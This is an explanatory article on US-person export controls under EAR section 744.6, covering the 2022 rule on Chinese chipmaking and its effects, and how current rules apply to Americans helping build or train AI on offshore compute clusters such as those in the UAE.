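# US-person export controls and Americans working on foreign AI compute

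## What is a US-person control, and how does it differ from a control on chips?

A US-person control is a rule that bars Americans from helping with certain foreign projects without a licence, even if all the equipment on the project is foreign. These controls are in a short section, numbered 744.6, of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. Most of the EAR restricts which items, such as chips, machine tools and programs, may go to which countries and recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018.

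In October 2022 BIS applied section 744.6 to advanced chipmaking in China, and American staff and toolmakers withdrew. Large AI data centres are now going up in other countries, especially in the Gulf, and Americans help build and run them. Whether Washington could make them stop in the same way depends first on how section 744.6 works and whom it binds.

### Controls on things and controls on people

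An ordinary export control applies to an item, which the EAR defines as any commodity, software or technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the items covered, which include everything in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign products made directly with American technology. Foreign goods are also covered if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, or more than 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For some sensitive goods, any amount of such content is enough. An American AI chip therefore remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If its owner in Abu Dhabi sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the sale is a "reexport" and may need a licence.

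The buyer's identity can matter too. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere.

In all these cases, an export, a reexport or a transfer within a country triggers the requirement. BIS has much less control over a chip that arrived lawfully and is already running. It may have attached conditions to the export licence, but some chips no longer need one. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 10 July 2026, lets agencies of the UAE government receive advanced chips without a licence. It gives the same access to eight American companies, including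 Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and to two Emirati ones, G42 and its affiliate Core42. Under the rule, approval for chips does not override the end-use and end-user restrictions in part 744 of the EAR, which include section 744.6.

A US-person control regulates what US persons do, so it can apply long after the last chip is delivered. Suppose a data centre contained only processors that foreign firms had designed and made without American technology. The item-based rules would not cover those processors, but an American who serviced them could still need a licence if the work supported an activity on BIS's list. A US-person control does not remove the chips, however, or stop anyone who is not a US person from using them.

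### Who is a US person

For the purposes of section 744.6, BIS's *Definitions of Terms* puts three groups in the category:

- any US citizen, permanent resident or "protected individual" (chiefly refugees and people with asylum);
- any company or other legal body organised under US law, including its foreign branches;
- any person in the United States.

A US citizen is a US person regardless of where they live, who pays their salary or whether they hold a second passport. Foreigners are also US persons while they are in the United States. An Indian engineer on a work visa in California is a US person until she leaves the country, so the control covers her remote work on a machine in Abu Dhabi just as it would cover an American's.

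| Person or firm | US person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American employed by an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | Yes | Citizenship |
| Delaware company and its Abu Dhabi branch | Yes | Organised under US law |
| The same company's subsidiary, incorporated in the UAE | No | Organised under foreign law |
| American employee of that subsidiary | Yes | Citizenship |
| Indian engineer living in Abu Dhabi, with no US residence rights | No | No qualifying tie |
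| The same engineer during a month's work in Seattle | Yes | Physically in the United States |

It is a fairly safe inference from the wording that a foreign subsidiary is not a US person. When BIS wants ownership to count, it writes an ownership test, and the definition of a US person has none. The same list of definitions has a separate term for encryption products, "U.S. subsidiary", which can include a foreign company once an American one holds 25 per cent of its votes. CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person* reproduces a Justice Department rule on another subject, with a nearly identical definition and worked examples. In those examples, a US company's foreign branch is a US person, but a subsidiary incorporated abroad is not, whatever the parent's stake. A foreign national outside the United States is not one either.

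Chip licensing classifies companies differently from the US-person control. The July 2026 rule extends an American company's approval to its subsidiaries, so an Emirati subsidiary of Microsoft would have the same status as its parent when receiving chips. But the subsidiary would not be a US person under section 744.6.

That status would give the subsidiary only limited protection, because its American employees and its parent would still be US persons. If the parent sends software updates, or an engineer in Seattle logs in to fix a network fault, a US person is performing a service for the site. Under a rule against such services, the subsidiary could keep its building, its contracts and its non-American staff, but it would have to operate without its American employees or its parent's support.

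### What counts as support

The current text of section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), forbids US persons to "support" five kinds of foreign activity without a licence. None of the five entries mentions AI or computing. Four concern weapons of mass destruction: nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and whole plants for making chemical-weapon precursors. The fifth is the work of military intelligence bodies in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

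A US person gives support by doing any of the following:

- shipping or sending a foreign item from one foreign country to another, knowing that it will go to a listed use or user;
- transferring such an item within a country, with the same knowledge;
- facilitating either of those movements;
- performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" a listed use or user.

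The last entry matters most to an engineer because it can apply even when no item moves. The examples in the eCFR text include buying, storing, servicing, financing and negotiating. The entry also covers "employment", so an engineer can violate the control simply by doing their job.

Whether the control applies then depends on what the person knows. The EAR define knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or from wilful avoidance of them. An American administrator who hears from colleagues that a customer is a front for a military intelligence service, and then deliberately avoids opening the customer's file, probably has knowledge under this definition. The fourth form of support requires even less, since the person need only know that the work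 *may* help.

The State Department's arms rules, the Energy Department's rules on nuclear assistance and the Treasury's sanctions take precedence over Section 744.6 where they already cover an activity.

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export or activity. For many goods, the EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let exporters proceed without applying, but none of them applies to the four weapons entries. BIS refuses a licence for those entries if the support would make a material contribution to the weapons, and it applies a presumption of denial to support for military intelligence. The application system was built for shipments of goods. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), written for the chipmaking controls, tell applicants to use the bureau's ordinary online form, mark the request as a reexport and enter "U.S. person activity" in the special purpose field.

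### How BIS gives notice

BIS can notify US persons that they need a licence because an activity *could* involve support for one of the listed uses or users, so they do not always have to work out for themselves whether the control applies. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice. BIS may send it to named persons, amend the EAR to include it, or publish it separately in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette.

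BIS can act quickly by giving notice to named persons. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give this notice. Oral notice can bind a company at once, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days. Lack of notice from BIS is no defence for a person who already has the necessary knowledge.

An amendment takes longer to draft, but ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the effective date. The UAE rule took effect four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS also chose an amendment for its 2022 chipmaking rule, reasoning that the work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction.

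### Country groups

Much of the EAR relies on lettered lists of countries. BIS's *Country Groups* gives the current membership, and three lists matter most for AI clusters abroad. Country Group A:5 contains close partners such as Britain, Germany and Japan, and has included the UAE since July 2026. Country Group A:6 is a smaller list of favoured partners, including Israel, Singapore and Taiwan. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS copies the members of D:5 from the State Department's embargo list, which prevails if the two differ.

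No Gulf monarchy is in D:5. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in two milder parts of group D, the lists for chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4). The UAE was in both until July 2026. The missile entry in section 744.6 applies to countries in D:4 and to Cuba, so it stopped covering American help with Emirati missiles when the UAE left D:4. The chipmaking rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in A:5 or A:6 countries, unless an entity based in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the company.

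### From weapons scientists to military intelligence

The control began as a measure against weapons proliferation. BIS (2024) dates it to August 1991, when the bureau restricted Americans' involvement in foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Executive Order 12938, of 14 November 1994, required BIS to keep regulating such activity. The control rested on presidential authority of this kind until 2018, when ECRA gave it its own statutory basis. ECRA also widened it by directing the President to control Americans' activities related to foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services.

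BIS used its new powers in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), a rule that took effect on 16 March 2021. The most prominent addition was military intelligence, but the changes of wording may have mattered as much. BIS replaced "export" and "reexport" with shipping and transmitting, to make clear that section 744.6 covers foreign items outside the rest of the EAR. It also changed the services covered from those a person knew would "directly assist" a listed use to those that would "support" it. Previously, a weapons project had counted as "use" only if it involved operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together; now any one of them is enough. Congress widened the statute again in December 2022 to cover foreign military, security and intelligence services generally, and BIS proposed matching rules in 2024. The text of section 744.6 in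 force in August 2026 still had only the narrower entry for military intelligence.

### Offshore frontier clusters and the people who run them

An offshore frontier cluster is a data centre outside the United States large enough to train the most capable AI models. It has a very large number of AI chips, connected closely enough to work on one training run, and the power and cooling to run them. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* describes the best-known example, Stargate UAE. G42 plans it as a one-gigawatt cluster, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. As of late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts were due to start up before the end of the year.

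Here, the UAE is the host state, the country where the cluster is located. Besides Americans and host-state nationals, such a site may employ people from other countries (third-country staff). How widely a US-person control would apply at such a site depends largely on who runs it, and there are three broad patterns.

In one arrangement, an American company runs a foreign cluster for itself or its customers. The company is a US person, and so is everyone who works on the cluster from inside the United States, whatever their nationality. If a subsidiary incorporated in the host state runs the site day to day, the subsidiary and its foreign employees are not US persons, but a ban on support by US persons would still stop the parent's engineers from helping them.

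In a joint operation, a host-state company might own the land, buildings and power supply, while an American partner installs the machines or manages their software. A US-person control would require the American partner to stop its share of the work. The local partner could continue its own share, or look for someone else to take over the rest.

In the last pattern, a host-state company runs the cluster and hires Americans one by one. The individual Americans are US persons, but the operator is not. Each American would have to decide whether to obey the rule, perhaps with no American employer to explain it or insist on it. G42 would fit this pattern today wherever it runs a site itself with Americans on its payroll, but that may soon change. Under the July 2026 rule, licence-free access to chips for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice, and both firms must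 become US companies by then or apply for approval again. If becoming a US company means incorporating under American law, each firm that does so will become a US person, including its foreign branches.

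## What did the 2022 rule on Chinese chipmaking forbid, and what did it achieve?

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced a package of controls to keep China from buying or making the most advanced chips. Most of the controls covered goods, but one part covered Americans, and it is the closest precedent for a rule that would make them stop working at an AI data centre abroad. BIS applied it to a commercial industry, gave people five days to comply, and included Americans whose Chinese employers had no duty to obey it. Many of them left or changed jobs within weeks. It is harder to say how much that hurt Chinese chipmaking, because the same package cut off American tools and parts.

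### What Americans had to stop doing

BIS issued the package as a single rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In it, BIS notified US persons that they needed a licence to do any of the following for advanced chip production in China:

- ship, send or transfer a foreign item to the factory;
- facilitate such a delivery;
- service a foreign item that the factory uses.

A "foreign item" here is one that is not subject to the EAR. Other provisions of the package dealt with items that are.

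The need for a licence depended on what the chip factory, or "fab", made. Covington, an American law firm, listed the thresholds for its clients:

- for logic chips, such as processors, a manufacturing process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or any design with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- for DRAM, the working memory of a computer, a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuit lines are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
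- for NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, 128 or more layers of memory cells.

An American who knew that a fab made such chips needed a licence to supply or service any foreign item for its production lines, even a common spare part. When she knew only that an item was for chip production in China, and could not tell how advanced the chips were, she needed a licence if the item fell into one of the EAR's categories of chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. She needed a licence for a short list of deposition tools, which lay thin films on a silicon wafer, regardless of the customer.

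Section 744.6 covers weapons and military intelligence, so BIS had to connect commercial chips to those uses. The existing prohibitions generally applied only to Americans who knew that their work contributed to a forbidden use. BIS reasoned that this was hard to know because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. Advanced chips also supply the computing power for modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles. An American who repaired a Dutch machine in a Chinese memory fab could therefore be supporting a weapons programme, even if neither she nor BIS could trace any chip to one. The argument relies on BIS's power to give notice that an activity "could" support a forbidden use.

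A public briefing on 13 October revealed the rule's wider aim. Thea Kendler, who then ran export administration at BIS, spoke at length about AI, which she said could speed up military decisions and help governments watch their citizens (Kendler, 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She also repeated the view of the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. That would be a reason to keep American skill out of Chinese fabs whether or not their chips were used in weapons.

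No licence exceptions applied. BIS would presume against granting a licence, except for Chinese plants of companies based in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, whose applications it would consider case by case. It expected about 1,700 extra applications a year from the whole package, but only five from the main provision on US persons. BIS did not explain the figure of five. Perhaps it thought that few Americans did such work, or perhaps it expected them to stop rather than apply for licences it would almost certainly refuse.

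The restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October, a day before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Two measures gave owners of goods more time, but did not give American engineers time to finish repairs. Shipments already on their way on 7 October could continue under the old terms until 7 November. Until April 2023, a temporary licence also let some companies keep testing and assembling advanced chips in China for customers elsewhere.

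BIS later defended its haste in a companion rule on computing chips (2023), writing that with six months' warning, Chinese buyers could have acquired key tools and stockpiled parts. That is a good reason to impose a control on goods quickly, but a weaker one for a control on people, because labour cannot be stockpiled. A fab could still have used the six months to finish installing machines and have its American staff train their successors, and the operator of an AI cluster could do the same.

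### The first answers to industry

By the time of Kendler's briefing, companies had sent BIS more than 100 questions about the package. Some asked whether US passport holders working in chip plants counted as US persons. Kendler referred the companies to the definition, which plainly covers such workers. She also said that a multinational company's plant in China might need a licence to keep producing, depending on whether it used items subject to the EAR or whether "a U.S. person is involved". One American employee could therefore bring a South Korean company's factory in China under the rule, which gave the company a reason to send that employee home.

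On 28 October, BIS published its first written answers, which interpreted its notice narrowly. BIS wrote that the notice applied to people who authorise the delivery of a foreign item to an advanced fab, carry out the delivery, or service the item. It did not cover administrative and clerical work, as long as the person did not know of a violation. It also did not cover development and production work with no direct link to supplying or servicing particular items for an advanced fab. BIS treated each building as a separate facility, so if one building on a campus made 14-nanometre chips and another made 28-nanometre chips, the restrictions applied only to the first.

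| What an American does | Licence needed under the October 2022 answers? |
|---|---|
| Approves delivery of a Chinese-made tool to an advanced fab | Yes |
| Repairs a foreign machine there that is outside the EAR | Yes |
| Books freight for a delivery that someone else approved | No |
| Prepares financial documents for the sale | No |
| Works on chip development without supplying or servicing equipment | Probably not |
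| Services ordinary foreign tools in a separate building that makes only older chips | No |

BIS cited "the policy objective of the rule" as its reason. It wanted to keep advanced fabs from getting or maintaining equipment, and a ban on booking freight would have added little.

The exemption for development and production work is more surprising. An engineer who works out why a batch of chips failed may be more useful to a fab than a repair technician, but on a plain reading, the notice did not cover her unless she also supplied or serviced equipment. Within three weeks, BIS had narrowed the rule to a ban on helping with equipment, from the broader ban on Americans supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking that its text suggested and news reports described.

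The ordinary controls on technology still limited what Americans could share. BIS later warned that anyone who had acquired technology or source code in the United States might need a licence under those controls to release it to Chinese nationals. The narrow reading of "support" applied only to the chipmaking notice. The term remained as broad as before for Americans who knowingly helped a weapons programme.

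Some companies stopped more than the rule required. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a revision of the rule, BIS said it regretted that companies "may have paused or ceased activities that were not ultimately restricted". One commenter had explained that a supplier that cannot find out what a fab makes will either drop the deal or apply for a licence it may not need, and lose the customer while it waits. BIS shared the concern but expected guidance to ease it, as it had with an earlier rule on military customers.

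Over-compliance of this kind made the control stricter in practice than its text required, at least for a time. Most of it came at the start, when the notice's scope was unclear, and BIS then worked to reduce it.

### Why BIS exempted Americans at allied companies

In January 2023 BIS extended the rule to Macau because goods sent there might end up on the mainland. In October 2023 it extended the rule to every country in Country Group D:5. It also clarified that "servicing" includes installation, so the rule barred Americans from setting up new foreign machines as well as repairing them.

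The most important change of October 2023 exempted individual Americans from the notice if they worked for a company based in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country, unless the company had a majority owner based in Macau or a D:5 country. The exemption took effect on 17 November. BIS described this change as "refining and better focusing" the restrictions.

Commenters had pushed for this change. One pointed out that no ally had told its own citizens that work on advanced chips in China might count as support for weapons. Another objected that the rule covered Americans working at the Chinese plants of companies based in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS replied that it wanted to address the security concerns "without unduly undermining the ability of U.S. persons to work for" American and allied companies.

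There was probably a practical reason too. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, is not a US person, so it could send Dutch or Taiwanese engineers to service a machine in Shanghai if its American engineers were barred from doing so. The Americans would lose the assignment, and perhaps in time the job, while the machine kept running. BIS made such a swap easy by advising Americans at multinational companies that they could comply by "simply excluding themselves" from the restricted work. It added that office staff were not "facilitating" that work if they passed a matter to colleagues who were not US persons while carrying out someone else's decision.

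Senior managers could less easily comply by recusing themselves from Chinese business. BIS said it would consider what an executive knew or should have known, and whether their decisions amounted to support. Keeping an American chief executive from hearing about Chinese orders could itself be a violation if the aim was to avoid the licence requirement.

The exemption covers only individuals. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a licence to send a covered foreign-made item to a Chinese fab, although its American employees no longer need their own. The exemption also applies separately to each job a person holds. In the eCFR's example, a freelancer who works for both an allied company and one based elsewhere needs a licence for restricted work for the second.

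Since the UAE joined Country Group A:5 in July 2026, the exemption also appears to cover Americans who work for Emirati companies. Under the current text, an American employed by an Abu Dhabi firm could service a foreign machine in a Chinese fab without a licence if the firm passed the ownership test. BIS probably did not intend this when it added the UAE to the group.

BIS also exempted plants that only assemble, test or package chips, provided they do not change the technology level. It exempted sites that only develop chips because it did not want to restrict teams who design phone chips in China for production elsewhere. By August 2026 the main provisions applied only to fabs whose owner or ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country. Applications still face a presumption of denial, but BIS considers them case by case where an item the rule does not cover would do the same job.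 Refusing those applications would mostly send the business to someone else.

After these changes, two groups still bear most of the weight of the rule: American companies, and individual Americans who work for Chinese ones.

### Who left

In mid-October 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that 43 Americans held senior executive posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, based on the companies' disclosures and websites (cited in Jeong, *What about US export controls*). Most were chief executives, vice-presidents or similar. According to Fortune (2022), the rule might affect hundreds of executives and professionals.

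Cao reported in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several of the executives had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China. Fortune pointed out that the rule might force them to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. The magazine also called it the first time that export controls on China had extended to people. That is a slight overstatement, since section 744.6 already barred Americans from supporting Chinese military intelligence, but BIS had not applied it to ordinary commercial careers on this scale.

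Suppliers responded first. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the leading American toolmakers, withdrew staff from Chinese fabs, including those of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main producer of NAND flash. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work.

The Financial Times reported on 28 October, the day BIS published its narrower reading, that YMTC had asked core American staff to leave. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey in a journal of the American Society of International Law, cites that report in its account of the first three months. The survey found that "numerous" American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry had resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other duties.

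Some of these outcomes hurt an employer more than others. A company that dismisses an engineer loses her knowledge, but if it moves her from servicing machines to chip development, it may keep most of what it valued and still comply with the rule as BIS later interpreted it. The survey has no figures on how many Americans took each course.

BIS had quickly allowed others to stay. It gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, the Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers with plants in China, permission to carry on for a year. The November 2023 exemption then covered Americans at companies from allied countries generally, including ASML. Americans at Chinese companies could stay if their work did not involve authorising, delivering or servicing the restricted equipment.

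Gerald Yin worked for American chip companies before he founded AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching machines, which carve patterns into wafers. AMEC's machines are Chinese products, but the notice still forbade him, as a US person, to approve their delivery to advanced Chinese fabs. He later gave up his US citizenship and continued to lead the company. Renunciation has drawbacks and requires legal steps, and few junior engineers have as much reason as a founder to do it. Those who do are permanently free of the control, unless they hold a green card or work from inside the United States.

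BIS had some leverage over employers too. In 2023 it warned that foreigners who directed Americans to do restricted work might be acting against US security interests, and that it could add them to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties who need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR. That threat would matter more to a Chinese toolmaker that depended on American parts than to one that had already lost access to them.

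### Telling the loss of staff from the loss of tools

The notice to US persons took effect five days after BIS had begun to cut off equipment, and more restrictions on equipment followed.

| Effective | Measure | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Control on listed tools | Certain American deposition tools, with their parts, software and technology |
| 7 October 2022 | Control on advanced fabs | Any item subject to the EAR for chip production there |
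| 7 October 2022 | Control on Chinese toolmaking | Any item subject to the EAR for making chip equipment in China |
| 12 October 2022 | Notice to US persons | American help with foreign items |
| November 2023 | Longer tool list | More kinds of deposition, etching, lithography and cleaning equipment |
| December 2024 | Entity List additions | Items subject to the EAR for named fabs, toolmakers and investors |

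On 7 October BIS also put YMTC on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. In December 2022 BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List.

The American toolmakers' withdrawal, the best-known result of the rule, is weak evidence for the power of a US-person control. The notice covered help with items *not* subject to the EAR. Most of what Applied Materials, Lam and KLA supply is American or contains American technology, and service engineers can do little without spare parts, software updates and technical data. The control on advanced fabs already required a licence for those from 7 October, so most of the engineers would have had little to do even without the notice. The notice did close a gap, because these companies might otherwise have supplied the fabs with items from abroad that fell outside the EAR.

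Another company's experience also shows that engineers who were idle in late 2022 had not necessarily been idled by a rule about people. The company depended on exporting parts and technology to China for crystal pullers, machines that produce the ingots from which wafers are cut. In a comment that BIS printed in 2023, it reported that its engineers had been advised to stop all work and that its supply-chain staff had nothing to do. The cause was the control on Chinese toolmaking, which applied to goods.

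The Americans at ASML, Naura and AMEC are better test cases of the control on people, because the equipment they worked with was often outside the EAR. ASML could replace them with its own non-American staff, and after a year BIS let them return. Naura and AMEC could not get substitutes from a foreign head office, and their Americans had to leave, change duties or change nationality. If the control on people had a strong effect of its own, it should be visible at companies like these two.

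When an American engineer leaves a Chinese fab, the colleagues who stay keep what they learned. In its answers of October 2022, BIS followed the principle that someone who has lawfully received controlled technology keeps the knowledge, and so needs no new licence to continue using it. The principle comes from the rules on sharing technology with foreign nationals, but it holds equally for a Chinese engineer who spent ten years working beside an American. The fab does lose the American's help with problems that nobody there has met before. That loss grows as the technology changes, but it would hardly appear in the first months of production figures.

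According to *The United States Announces Export Controls*, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40 per cent in November 2022. The survey presents this as an immediate effect of the controls, and some of it surely was, but the world memory market was also in a slump, so some buyers had other reasons to order less. Import data also don't show whether machines already in Chinese fabs broke down, or who repaired them.

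The tools may have mattered more than the staff. Kendler said that BIS had chosen tools essential to high-end production that came only from the United States, so a fab that lost them could not get replacements elsewhere. Skilled service staff were scarce, but not all of them were American. But BIS noted in 2023 that equipment exporters typically keep staff on site to help operate their machines. If so, a fab that lost its on-site teams would soon have had trouble, especially if it was still installing a production line. Each loss also made the other worse, because a missing part matters more when nobody from the manufacturer is there to improvise a repair, and an engineer can do less without the part.

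Commenters warned BIS that foreign companies would, over time, "design out" American products to escape the rules. Employers could avoid American workers for the same reason. A foreign company that has had to remove Americans at five days' notice has a reason to hire someone else next time, and each such decision leaves Washington with fewer Americans to withdraw from foreign companies.

### How the Chinese companies fared

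The leading Chinese chipmakers continued operating, and several passed the rule's thresholds. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones, well past the 16/14-nanometre limit. YMTC later sold flash memory with more than 200 layers, above the threshold of 128. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of DRAM, was selling the newer DDR5 type by early 2025.

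These companies would very probably have achieved more with free access to American equipment and staff, so the controls still had some effect. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and had shown that it could make 7-nanometre chips before October 2022, so its phone processors partly reflect tools and training from an earlier period. But if the aim was to halt advanced production at Chinese fabs, the controls as a whole, including the restrictions on US persons, did not achieve it.

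AMEC is the clearest example of how a company can absorb a control on its American staff. Its revenue rose from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to about 9.1 billion in 2024. The notice to US persons threatened the company's leadership, but the same package's controls on American tools pushed Chinese fabs to buy from a domestic supplier. The growth shows that the demand Washington created for Chinese tools outweighed whatever the company lost in people, but it does not prove that AMEC's American staff were easy to replace.

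Two years after the original rule, the US government was still pursuing the same aim. In December 2024 it added fabs, equipment makers and investment companies to the Entity List (Fortune, 2024). BIS was again using a control on items. Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said the purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using American technology to make advanced chips at home.

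## Do the rules in force cover Americans who help train AI abroad?

BIS has published no notice about AI data centres like its notice on Chinese chip fabs. The closest equivalent is a two-page policy statement of 13 May 2025, in which BIS (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence to help train AI models for companies from China and other embargoed countries. The warning applies only if the American also knows that the model will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. Most work at a Gulf cluster therefore needs no licence under section 744.6. A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is much stricter with foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, but it appears to control chips and not to change the rules on people.

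### The policy statement of May 2025

BIS found that access to advanced chips for AI training could enable weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It listed three activities that may need a licence. The first is supplying these chips to a data-centre operator that will train models for parties headquartered in those places, and the second is transferring them for the same purpose when they are already abroad. The third covers US persons, who may need a licence for any support, contract, service or employment that they know will or may assist such training.

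An American needs a licence on this basis only if she knows two things:

- her work will or may assist AI training for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- the model will have a weapons or military-intelligence use or user.

The condition about the model's use is easy to miss because BIS put it in the sentence that introduces the list, and the entry on US persons mentions only where the customer is headquartered. BIS itself omitted the condition further down, where it referred companies to its guidance on suspicious customers.

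Summaries have the same gap. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, includes both conditions at first, but in the closing paragraph the firm warns of enforcement against services that assist AI training for parties in China or other countries of concern, without mentioning weapons or military intelligence. Someone who read only that paragraph would think that an American needs a licence to help a Chinese retailer train a customer-service chatbot. Under the policy statement, she needs one only if she knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

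The condition also follows from the regulation. According to the eCFR, BIS last amended section 744.6 in January 2025, four months before the policy statement, and AI training is not among the five activities the section lists. BIS cited the existing definition of support and did not invoke its power to give notice to US persons. The statement is therefore best read as explaining how the old list applies to AI.

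WilmerHale argued that guidance of this kind gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger licence requirements. This is partly true, because a cloud company can no longer plausibly claim that it never considered whether a customer might train a military model on rented chips. But nobody can learn a particular customer's intentions from a general warning, and section 744.6 depends on what the American knows about the particular work she is helping with.

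Deliberate ignorance is no defence, so an American who works for a Gulf operator would be unwise to ignore warning signs. According to WilmerHale, the red flags that BIS published on the same day include a cloud provider that cannot confirm its own customers are headquartered outside China. BIS also advised chip sellers to check whether a data centre has the infrastructure for servers drawing more than 10 megawatts.

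BIS set a lower threshold for acting against foreign companies. It warned that it could add them to the Entity List, even if they broke no rule, for training models that *could* support weapons or military intelligence for parties headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A Gulf operator that depends on American chips therefore has reason to turn away some Chinese customers whom its American engineers could lawfully serve.

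### What the military-intelligence and weapons entries cover

The military-intelligence entry of section 744.6 covers ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but none of the Gulf monarchies. An American could therefore help train a model for Emirati or Saudi military intelligence without a licence under this entry, though they might need the State Department's permission under its arms rules.

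The entry is also narrow within the countries it names. The EAR define a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces. Neither a Chinese internet company nor an ordinary infantry unit meets that definition. The entry can still apply to an American's work for the company if the American knows that the model it is training will go to such an organisation.

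The weapons entries cover more countries than the policy statement might suggest. The entry for chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide. The missile entry still covers Saudi Arabia and Qatar, though no longer the UAE. If an American knew that a Saudi company was training a model to design missiles for the kingdom, she would need a licence to help, even if no party from a D:5 country was involved.

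The policy statement covers training, which BIS defined as feeding a model large amounts of data while optimisation algorithms assess and improve its performance. It does not mention inference, the running of a finished model. Section 744.6 does not distinguish between the two, so an American who knowingly ran a finished model for Chinese military intelligence would be performing a service for a listed user.

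### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On the day of the policy statement, BIS also announced that it would not enforce its most ambitious AI export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had published it on 15 January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that depended on which tier a country was in. It also created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a full set can run the model. The announcement came two days before companies had to start complying, and BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

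The AI Diffusion Rule does not appear in the eCFR's list of amendments to section 744.6, so its repeal did not narrow the US-person control. The repeal did abolish the separate export classification for model weights. If that classification had survived, an American abroad could have been free to help train an advanced model but still have needed a licence to send its weights to another country.

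The long gap between dropping the rule and repealing it caused confusion about chip licensing. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), companies were unsure after May 2025 whether the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". BIS chose to let staff keep working for now, although it could have disrupted data centres that were already running by casting doubt on whether anyone could lawfully maintain chips supplied without the right licence.

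### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. A customer in Shanghai could use a chip in Malaysia without anyone exporting it to China. The law firm Wiley traced this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

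BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap. The interim final rule took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the government's term.

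The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips and servers if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and whether access is direct or indirect, so an operator cannot avoid it by selling through a middleman. BIS considers applications case by case.

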